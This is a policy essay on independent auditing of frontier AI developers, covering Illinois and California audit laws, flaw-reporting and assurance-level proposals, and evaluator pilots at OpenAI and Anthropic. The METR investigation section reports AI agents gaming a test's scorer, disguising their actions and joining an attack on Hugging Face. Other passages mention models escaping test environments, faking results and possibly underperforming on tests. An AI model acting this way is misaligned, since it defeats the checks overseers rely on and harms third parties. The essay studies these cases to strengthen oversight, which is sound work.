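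The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring specialists. No public body has to approve the choice. The act does not require a developer to change auditors after a number of years, or bar an auditor from going to work for a company it has just audited.

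The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. But the developer may make the auditor read them on its premises, forbid notes and copies, and impose a duty of confidentiality. The World Bank sets similar conditions for villagers who want to read an investigation report early, but these conditions hinder an auditor more, because an auditor has to document the basis of each finding. The act does not mention interviews with staff or tests on the model, so an auditor who wanted either would have to argue that it counted as necessary material.

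The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale for each and any recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have and how the auditor manages them;
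- the method and the kinds of information examined;
- the lead auditor's signature.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that every model will get two weeks of outside testing before release, but one of its four new models gets only nine days. The auditor would have to decide whether the five missing days were material. If so, the report would describe the shortfall and give the developer's reason for it. The developer would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations or reply to them.

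Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. In the example, the developer could hardly justify hiding the number of days, but it could probably hide the testers' findings on the model's ability to help with biological weapons.

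Even officials who ask to see the report are entitled only to a version with these redactions. The act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from the state's freedom of information law, so legislators evidently expected that officials might sometimes obtain one, perhaps during a lawsuit. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

The act doesn't give the auditor a right to publish anything or to object to a redaction. METR negotiated a better position in its review of Anthropic, since it could at least disclose that the company had redacted evidence. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a more open arrangement for federal law. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, evaluators would publish their own reviews, judge whether the developer's redactions were appropriate and be free to criticise its conduct,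 provided they kept confidential information secret.

### Reports from the public in Illinois

Any member of the public may report a "critical safety incident" through a channel that the emergency management agency must set up. As in California, the report must describe the event and explain why it qualifies. Developers have 72 hours to submit their own reports. The agency and the Attorney General must review developers' reports but need not review those from the public. The act copies California's narrow definition of an incident, so an episode like the attack on Hugging Face might not qualify in Illinois either.

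A report from the public cannot change what the annual audit covers, because the act fixes the audit's scope. It also cannot trigger a new audit, because the act gives neither the agency nor the Attorney General the power to order one.

The auditor may never learn of the incident report. Officials are allowed to pass these reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but not to auditors. An auditor could not obtain one through a freedom of information request either, because incident reports are exempt. From 2029 the agency must send the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymized summary of the incidents that officials have reviewed. An auditor who obtained this summary would probably find it too vague to identify a particular model.

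Outside information could still reach the auditor indirectly. A framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so the auditor can ask for the company's files on any incidents the company knew about. Each report on a new model must also include a way for people to contact the developer. A researcher who used it to describe a failed safeguard would leave a record that the auditor could later ask to see. She could also write to the auditor who signed the previous year's report, if the company had rehired that auditor, but neither the company nor the auditor would have to read or answer her message.

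If the Illinois act had applied in February 2026, OpenAI's next audit would have had to cover whether the company followed its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, even if nobody had complained. The auditor could have asked for the proxy evaluations and the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, which the Midas Project could not see. This would have been an improvement on California, where the only public official who could examine the matter did not have to. But the answer might have taken a year or more, because the act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The Midas Project would also have had no right to contest the conclusion if the auditor had accepted OpenAI's reading of its framework.

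### Who can enforce the Illinois law

Illinois's emergency management agency can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file an annual statement disclosing its owners and contact details. Only the Attorney General can seek other penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, misleading the public, not reporting an incident and failing to follow the framework. An audit could give the Attorney General a documented breach to act on, though a critical audit is not itself a violation. Since developers will probably use much the same framework in both states, California's Attorney General could also draw on the audit.

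The act gives private individuals and organisations no right to sue over a breach. Such a right would have let watchdogs act when the Attorney General did not. It would also have made every adverse audit a possible basis for lawsuits, including some from rivals. Developers that feared these lawsuits would have had more reason to choose a lenient auditor and redact heavily. The act leaves remedies under other laws intact, so nonprofits could still bring a case like the one they filed in San Francisco in November, if they could show standing.

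The act's penalties apply to developers. An auditor who missed an obvious breach would face no sanction under it, and the public has no channel for reporting breaches.

### California's verification organisations

California started with the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating "independent verification organisations". These are AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of a system or model and in choosing the assessment methods. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the application requirements and criteria, but the law sets no date for the first designation.

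Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must also develop a procedure for suspending or removing an organisation that considers:

- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in its application, audit reports or disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence;
- inadequate documentation;
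- conduct that reasonably calls its integrity, objectivity or competence into question;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

A verification organisation may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The organisation must not rely on the company for its operations or management, and the company must not control the organisation's conclusions.

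SB 813 states that it does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. The press release *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. Developers also do not have to publish assessment results. Each organisation must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, governance and funding, but the report need not include its findings about any company.

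A developer might still want an assessment to reassure customers or to help it in court. The first version of the bill to address AI would have given developers a powerful incentive, because a developer whose model injured someone could have defended itself by showing that an approved organisation had certified the model. Legislators weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Under the final law, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This is better for victims, because companies cannot buy protection from lawsuits, but it gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit.

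### From a seat on a commission to consultation

In July 2026 the bill still included a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. Its members would have been a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, two people from AI businesses, an academic, an accountant, and the Attorney General or a deputy. Originally, the governor would have appointed most of them. Encode, the advocacy group that had criticised OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex, would support the bill only if the legislature appointed some. The bill's author agreed to let the Speaker of the Assembly appoint the civil society member and a Senate committee appoint the workers' representative.

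This commission would have written the standards that auditors applied, with a minimum tier for legal compliance and an advanced tier for developers that went substantially further. Independent experts could have proposed advanced standards for the commission to evaluate.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to set standards for fields as different as health care, transport and finance. It also complained that the bill left unclear whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure, which includes public comment and court review. In reply, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested more staff or specialist working groups.

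The final law has working groups but no commission, tiers or procedure for outsiders to propose standards. The Government Operations Agency must consult "as appropriate" with any of nine categories of people and organisations, one of which covers consumer protection, labour and civil society organisations. The working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Civil society therefore lost a guaranteed vote on the standards, and the agency could probably comply with the law without consulting any civil society organisation.

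The loss was limited, though, because one member in seven could not have decided much alone and the commission would not have heard complaints against particular developers. The Midas Project could have argued for a rule on how auditors should treat ambiguous frameworks, but it still could not have asked for a ruling on OpenAI's framework.

### A register of auditors and a way to report them

AB 1405 deals with the conduct of individual auditors. The chaptered text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the same agency to open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This could include a voluntary check on compliance with SB 53. It probably excludes the Illinois audit, because other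 parts of the text suggest that "state law" means California's.

Auditors must publish the standards they use and the basis for any claims about how reliable their methods are. They may not evaluate their own work for the client or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, held a job with the client that carried significant responsibility for the subject of the audit. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client while the audit is under way. An earlier version would have banned such jobs for 12 months after the audit, but the final law lets auditors start negotiating as soon as the work is finished, and the hope of a job could make them lenient during the audit.

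The audit report must cover the results, possible remedies for each deficiency and whether the client has followed its own safety protocols within the audit's scope. It must also disclose any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. If a developer had prevented the auditor from seeing test results, for example, the auditor would have to record that in the report. But the law requires the auditor to give this report only to the client.

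Any individual may use the agency's website to report misconduct by a registered auditor. The law opens this channel to "natural persons", so an organisation would presumably have to file through one of its members. The agency must keep the report while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterwards, and must share it with other state agencies where enforcement requires it. The agency may choose whether to investigate, and the law does not entitle the complainant to a reply.

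If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. It must first give the auditor notice and a reasonable chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules are exempt from some of these requirements. When the agency finds that one of them has broken the law, it must inform the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate and report back.

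| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| Who receives the results? | The public and the state, with redactions | The law does not specify | The client |
| What can the public report? | Critical safety incidents | No channel of its own | Misconduct by registered auditors |
| What must officials do with a report? | They may review it | – | Keep it; they may investigate |

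Outsiders will find the misconduct channel hard to use if they can't see the audits. In New York City, outsiders found faulty bias audits because employers had to publish them, and the State Comptroller found more when its staff rechecked the published results. A California watchdog might never know that an audit took place. Employees of the auditor or the developer will be best placed to report a bad audit. AB 1405 protects the auditor's employees from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that the firm is breaking the rules.

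### Capacity, cost and who goes first

Opponents argued that the auditing profession these laws rely on barely exists. In a letter against an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. The trade groups represent companies that would face audits, but the Alliance for Secure AI, which supported both California bills, also complained that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI.

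Illinois will require audits a year before California has to open its register. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those cover how to gather and weigh evidence in general, not how much biological testing a new model needs. A guaranteed set of clients may encourage capable firms to enter the market, and waiting for perfect standards could delay audits indefinitely. But Illinois risks repeating New York City's experience, where the law created demand for audits before anyone was checking their quality.

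In 2024 Anthropic recommended developing outside testing gradually, because nobody yet knew what the standards should be. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory testing and audits modeled on aircraft safety, and he wanted the government to be able to block a release. The company also suggested public or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on the developers they assess. Neither Illinois nor California adopted such funding, although it would address the main weakness of letting a company pay its own auditor.

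Charging auditors for the cost of supervising them could keep some of them out. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), the Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of that bill would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year. If 20 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the lower figure, each would pay $250,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a small nonprofit with better knowledge of AI might not. The final version caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but doesn't require them to cover all of it, so California's legislature could subsidise the register. Illinois charges its administrative costs to the large developers, which can afford them far more easily.

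TechNet also warned of a patchwork of state rules, citing separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. SB 813 partly addresses this concern by requiring the agency to accept, where practicable, audits prepared for similar requirements elsewhere, so a developer might be able to use its Illinois audit in California.

Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois Senate, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. McNerney said California was taking the lead because the federal government was "unable or unwilling" to act.

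### What federal law could change

Levi and colleagues report that Illinois enacted SB 315 although the Trump administration strongly opposed any state law regulating AI developers. Congress could override such laws, but it could also require audits itself. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year. A federal centre would license the auditors, receive their results, refer breaches for enforcement and discipline auditors who broke the rules. The bill would combine a duty to have audits, as in Illinois, with supervision of the auditors, as in California. The committee's summary mentions no way for the public to request an audit.

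Illinois law already allows for developers to follow federal rules in place of the state's. The state's emergency management agency must designate any federal law, regulation or guidance that requires comparably strong independent audits and has requirements for reporting critical safety incidents at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal rules then counts as complying with the state's, to the extent that it meets the federal ones. A purely voluntary federal testing programme would therefore not release a developer from the Illinois audit.

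## Two proposals: flaw reports from outsiders and audits with inside access

The Illinois audits will not start until 2028, and outsiders will have no say in what they cover. One group of researchers has designed a standard way for outsiders to report flaws in AI models, and another has described what an auditor would need to see inside a developer. Since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, developers have accepted parts of the second proposal, but they still decide who gets access and what those people can examine.

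### What a flaw report contains

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI needs a system for reporting flaws like the one security researchers use for ordinary software. Someone who finds a way into a banking app can usually look up whom to tell and what to send. There may be no such channel for reporting that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, so the person who discovers it may just post a screenshot.

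Their standard form asks for:

- the reporter's identity, the system and its version;
- the time of the fault and the session in which it appeared;
- a description of the fault and the policy it breaks;
- its severity, how common it is and whom it could harm;
- for claims about how often a fault occurs, test material that others can rerun and a statistical argument.

A report with all of this would pass most reasonable admissibility tests. The format best suits claims about safeguards, because anyone can rerun a jailbreak. It would poorly suit the Midas Project's accusation that OpenAI had left out a step, because an outsider could not reproduce that by running a test.

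One flaw can affect several companies, because a jailbreak written for one model sometimes works on others, and a flaw in a model can affect every product built on it. Longpre and colleagues therefore want a shared centre to pass flaw reports on to every affected developer. But the centre would not examine the developers, and each company would still decide what to do about a report. Flaw reports could trigger a review only if an audit body agreed to treat them as grounds for one.

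### How many tries make a finding

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can bring a refusal nine times and a dangerous answer the tenth. If a request has a probability *p* of producing a failure, the number of tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| True failure rate | Tries needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
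| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Suppose a tester reports a prompt that defeats a safeguard 2% of the time, and an engineer at the company tries it 20 times. She has a 67% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and she may close the report in good faith.

It takes more work to show that a developer has understated a failure rate. Suppose the company claims that at most 1% of such requests get a dangerous answer. The tester sends the same request 400 times, each in a fresh session, and receives 10 dangerous answers. If the claim were true, she would see a result that bad less than 1% of the time. This is good evidence against the claim, although her estimate of the true rate still ranges from roughly 1.4% to 4.5%. She must also count every attempt. If she tried 50 prompts and reported only the worst, part of that prompt's failure rate would be luck, and she would need to test it again with a new set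 of runs.

Developers also change the models, filters and hidden instructions behind a product without changing its name. Suppose the company repeats the 400 requests a month later and gets no dangerous answers. If the rate were still 2.5%, the chance of that would be about 1 in 25,000, so something must be different. But an outsider cannot tell whether the company quietly fixed the fault or the tester made a mistake in the original test. Recording the version helps only if the developer has kept a copy and lets someone run it.

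### Protection for testers

A tester who sends four hundred dangerous requests from one account looks much like an attacker. The tester may have broken the developer's terms of use, and the developer may close the account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and another group of colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith.

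Some companies already protected people who looked for conventional security holes, but Anthropic and Meta reserved the final say on whether a tester had acted in good faith. OpenAI had extended this protection to academic research on model safety, but its ordinary terms at the time prohibited bypassing its safety measures, which testing a jailbreak requires. A researcher without a university post could not be sure which rule applied.

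In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still calling for safe harbours, which suggests that the existing promises had not solved the problem. They want protection for safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established good practice. Without conditions, a criminal caught attacking a model could claim to have been testing it.

### Evidence from employees

A flaw report can show what a model does, but not whether the company knew about the fault or skipped a test, which employees may know. The Midas Project had to argue from an older model's benchmark scores, whereas someone who had seen the results of OpenAI's autonomy tests could have told an auditor which document to ask for.

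California protects employees who take such concerns to the Attorney General. It is less clear how safe they are when they talk to an evaluator their employer has invited. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this.

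Outsiders cannot tell which account is accurate without seeing the messages. Even if OpenAI's is, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to talk and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

Employees can also be wrong. They may know only one team's work or hold a grudge, so an auditor needs records to check what they report.

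### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as one in which an independent third party with deep, secure access to non-public information verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. They define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available, and they mostly leave aside models that anyone can download.

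They expect tests on public products to reveal less over time. Developers may use their most dangerous systems only internally, or give selected customers versions with fewer safeguards. A capable model might also deliberately do badly on a test.

The audit would cover the whole company, because a test of one model can miss risks that arise elsewhere. For example, a model may refuse every dangerous request, but if the company guards it poorly, a criminal could steal it and remove the safeguards. The auditor would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction.

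The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from time-limited audits of a system to continuous checking.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of existing practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
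| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an AAL-1 auditor might have read the autonomy results that OpenAI supplied and judged whether they supported its conclusion. An AAL-2 auditor might also have interviewed the Safety Advisory Group and read its records. Only an AAL-4 audit could have ruled out the possibility that OpenAI had run a second set of tests and hidden the results.

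Auditors would get more access at higher levels, which could include the model's internals, the training process, the company's use of computing power, its governance records and interviews with staff. They would also state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and the conclusions would lapse when those conditions changed. Otherwise, a company could keep advertising a clean report on one version of a model long after replacing that version.

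### Choosing and paying the auditor

Brundage and colleagues want private firms and nonprofits to do the audits, because governments may lack the expertise and speed. This arrangement leaves the auditor dependent on the company that hires it. They propose standard terms of engagement, so that a developer cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and disclosure of all financial ties. People would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but do not require any of these to be in place before audits start.

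A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, would supervise the auditors. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and a government would give final approval to its standards. New York City's own checks missed many potential violations in bias audits, which suggests that such a body is essential.

The audit proposal responds to worries about secrecy and security by noting that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, possible buyers and the people they hire to test their defences. A few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive files on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI tools might summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. The company's board would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases, and the public would get a redacted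 version. This is a convincing answer for most records, but it depends on trusting the auditors who read the files and, where AI writes the summaries, the AI as well.

They address capture less fully, since safeguards against conflicts of interest do little about an auditor's need to be invited back. Some evaluators do criticise their hosts. In May, METR (2026) concluded that one section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

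The paper's eight principles include reviews triggered by events such as a new release or a serious incident, but none makes an outsider's complaint a trigger. A flaw report could help a developer or auditor recognise that such an event had occurred, but the person who sent it would have no standing to trigger a review.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to a review of this sort on 29 July, eight days after admitting its part in the attack on Hugging Face. No law required the review, and OpenAI agreed to it before fifteen attorneys general wrote to the company. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, went to OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit. They planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total.

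According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, and the researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions concerned what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. The researchers did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans for preventing another attack. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

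The researchers received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents posted on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. This access let them correct Hugging Face's belief that the intruder was after the solutions to its test. About 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

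Some of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve by the permitted method, and within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to generate the codes that would count as success. They believed the scorer would check their records and disqualify them for cheating, so they tried to fool it, although OpenAI had not switched on any such check. In about 7% of the records, agents had successfully disguised some of their actions, but only on a small scale.

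OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 records, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. This set had gaps, which the researchers pointed out in their draft reports. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them a set of 1,196, chosen by whether an agent had used the message board. The researchers then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and estimated that the new set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. If they had stopped after the two days they had planned, they would have published a conclusion based largely on records the company had picked.

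They still could not rerun the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and they could not search the company's systems themselves. The records were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. The copies missed data and sometimes invented findings. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the copies had lied about the other agents, but were not confident they would have noticed.

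OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the review. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the public version, while the private report had more than 100. METR said at the top of the public version that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the text noted it.

Wijk and colleagues also admit that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it shows how an honest evaluator can soften a report without taking money. An investigator whom the company could not turn away would have less reason to do so.

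METR wants such investigations to become routine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants companies to track these incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR was investigating Anthropic's incidents by October, after Claude models had broken out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems.

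### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators stay longer than investigators like METR's team in August, and can look for problems before an accident reveals them.

Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first auditor with inside access. Anthropic pays for the work, and according to Tom's Guide, the two firms already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a developer should audit it. Accenture may do careful work, but it would have more to lose than METR from a dispute with Anthropic.

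METR received wider access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report from 15 October, describes six METR employees with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

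Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations, according to a person familiar with them. It is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge.
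- The top tier, which METR uses, adds employee-like access.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. This is the kind of claim that is hardest for the public to test, but Anthropic can stop SecureBio from publishing. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards.

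METR disclosed such redactions in its October assessment of research speed at Anthropic, so readers knew how much they had to take on trust. But Anthropic chose the evaluator and the terms, and nobody outside the company could have forced it to accept either.

### OpenAI's narrower pilot

OpenAI moved more slowly. In September it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Security researchers accept similar delays because describing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The delay makes less sense for a finding that the company skipped a required test, because publishing that helps attackers much less.

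On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, employ co-authors of the Brundage paper. The fourth, Goodfire, studies what happens inside models as they run. Apollo Research describes its part in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length.

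| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks | METR sets its priorities within that run; a second assessment awaits agreement |
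| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |

The pilot falls short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the assessors' team members and chooses which employees they may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but other critics agree that the assessment is limited. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. She added that interviews help outsiders notice what they have missed.

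According to the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on the approved list. It may not publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule helps keep unverified claims out of print, but it also means that an employee who wants to report something must expect the company to find out, and few would risk that after October's dismissals. All three dismissed researchers, who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, described the pilot as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

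Apollo did secure some useful rights. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but it may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm an employee's account, Apollo may report the refusal.

OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. First agreements are often cautious, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with about eight more weeks and broader access in early 2027.

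OpenAI had invited four organisations to examine its models and tests. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a question the Midas Project had raised nine months earlier, in February.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers also promised outside scrutiny in a voluntary accord they signed at the White House on 29 September. The accord encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Formosa Deportiva. The debate that followed did not settle who would pay these auditors, how much they would see or whom they would report to.

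ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its November pilot supports its commitments under the accord. The company says it had agreed to independent assessments of its "safety controls". Apollo's and Transluce's projects arguably count, because they examine whether OpenAI would detect a misbehaving model. But an auditor of safety controls would normally also check whether managers follow them, and no law requires OpenAI to include that check.

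## How an outside finding could lead to an audit of a frontier developer

Embedded assessors work on questions they have agreed on with the developer, and outsiders cannot add their own. A scheme that let outsiders add questions could take most of its parts from existing schemes.

Such a scheme could also have used another finding by The Midas Project. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), which relays a Fortune report from September, describes a second OpenAI framework, published in May. The framework calls for rating each new model from one to three in four risk categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project said it could find no such ratings for three releases, most recently GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it complies with the law and had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach.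 It says the newer document explains how its practices match regulatory requirements. The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment of loss of control. An auditor could begin by asking OpenAI whether the ratings exist.

### An invented case

The company, nonprofit and documents in this example are invented. Brackwater, a frontier developer, uses a filter to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. Section 4.2 of its framework requires outside specialists to spend ten working days before each release trying to get past the filter, adapting their attacks to how the filter reacts. Under the same section, a test with a fixed list of known jailbreaks is not sufficient.

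Brackwater then releases a model called Heron. The system card reports that the filter blocked 1,974 of 2,000 prompts from a fixed list (98.7%) and concludes that the required safeguards are in place. It mentions no other test. A nonprofit called Testwatch compares the two documents and notices the problem.

The published evidence does not support Brackwater's published claim, so Testwatch has reason to ask the company about it. Brackwater may still have followed its rule, because it could have run the longer test and left it out of the card.

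| Step | Choice to be made | Model | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Who may file? | British super-complaints, which only expert organisations can make | – |
| Admissibility test | How much evidence is enough? | The British rule that the regulator must be able to verify the evidence | 2 weeks |
| Written reply | Must the developer answer? | The World Bank's deadline for its managers | 3 weeks |
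| Decision to audit | Who decides? | South Korea's committee with a majority of outsiders | 2 weeks |
| Confidential access | What may the auditor see? | The second assurance level proposed by Brundage and colleagues | 6 weeks |
| Published result | What does the public learn? | Illinois's redacted audit report | 2 weeks |
| Duty to respond | Must the developer act? | New York City's reply to the State Comptroller's recommendations | 4 weeks |

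The time limits are illustrative. All of this would need a new law, because a developer could ignore unwelcome questions under a voluntary scheme.

### A short admissibility test

The UK Government's *Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* (2025) require the evidence in a super-complaint to be relevant, current and objective. The regulator must also be able to interpret the evidence for itself and check its source. Ofcom's *Guidance on super-complaints under the Online Safety Act 2023* (2026) records a dispute over how strictly to apply this standard. TikTok wanted evidence comparable to peer-reviewed research, while the Marie Collins Foundation, a charity, thought Ofcom had already set "an obstructively high bar".

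The right standard of evidence depends on the claim. A finding that a filter fails 3% of the time needs a proper sample and a record of every attempt. Testwatch's finding needs only two documents, and peer review would delay it by months without making it stronger. Five questions would cover both kinds of finding.

| Question | Testwatch's answer |
|---|---|
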